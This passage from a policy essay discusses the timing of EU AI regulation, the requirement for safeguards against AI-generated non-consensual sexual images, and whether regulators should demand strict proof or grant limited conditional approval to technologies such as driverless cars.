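The Commission had proposed that the duties start once it confirmed that the standards were ready, with a final date as a backstop. The legislators made one improvement by adopting fixed dates only, so the duties will begin whether or not the standards are ready. But the Commission "should ensure" that supporting measures are in place "in due time", and it faces no penalty if they are not. The legislators could also postpone the dates again.

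The same regulation is much stricter about AI that makes sexual images of real people without their consent. From 2 December 2026, a company may not put a system on the EU market without reasonable and adequate safeguards if people could foreseeably and repeatedly use it to make such images. The safeguards must "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the abuse. This requirement sets no maximum failure rate, but a company cannot meet it by planning to add safeguards later.

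Critics disagree about what was wrong with the original timetable. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the EU postponed its excessive demands on high-risk systems without reducing them. If she is right, finished standards would make the demands clearer but no less excessive. Someone who thinks the demands are sound would object to the delay because it leaves people unprotected.

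### Whether strict proof blocks useful technology

A regulator who insists on all six features will sometimes keep out a technology that would have saved lives. The evidence for driverless cars came from driving on public roads, and no company could have produced it beforehand. A numerical limit can also be too strict. Ryan Boone, the analyst who defended the Pentagon's reversal, thought the 2008 dud-rate policy was perhaps too stringent, according to the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments. Proof also costs money, and a £500,000 test that is trivial for Google may be impossible for a company with ten employees.

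Conditional approval solves much of this problem. Suppose a new driverless service at full scale would prevent 100 deaths a year if it works as promised and cause 100 extra deaths a year if it does not, and nobody knows which is more likely. Approving it everywhere for a two-year trial risks 200 extra deaths. Approving it at 5 per cent of full scale risks 10, and the regulator still learns whether to expand it. But if the service works, 190 people will die during the limited trial whom full approval would have saved, so a regulator with good early evidence should expand the service quickly.

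Limited approval also helps newcomers, who can start with a small permit and pay for larger tests as they earn money. Governments can further reduce big companies' advantage by paying for shared tests. The requirement should depend on how many people the product exposes to harm, since a ten-person company can release software to millions. Accepting promises instead also favors incumbents, because a company that delays its launch until its safeguard works gains nothing over a well-known competitor that launches first and promises the safeguard later.

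Some problems appear only at scale. For example, a few driverless cars rarely obstruct a fire engine, but a large fleet might. Each expansion therefore needs new evidence rather than a repeat of the last test.

Conditional approval also requires that the regulator be able to take back what it approved. It can't take back published AI models or submunitions already lying in a field, so the safeguard for hazards like these has to work before the first release.
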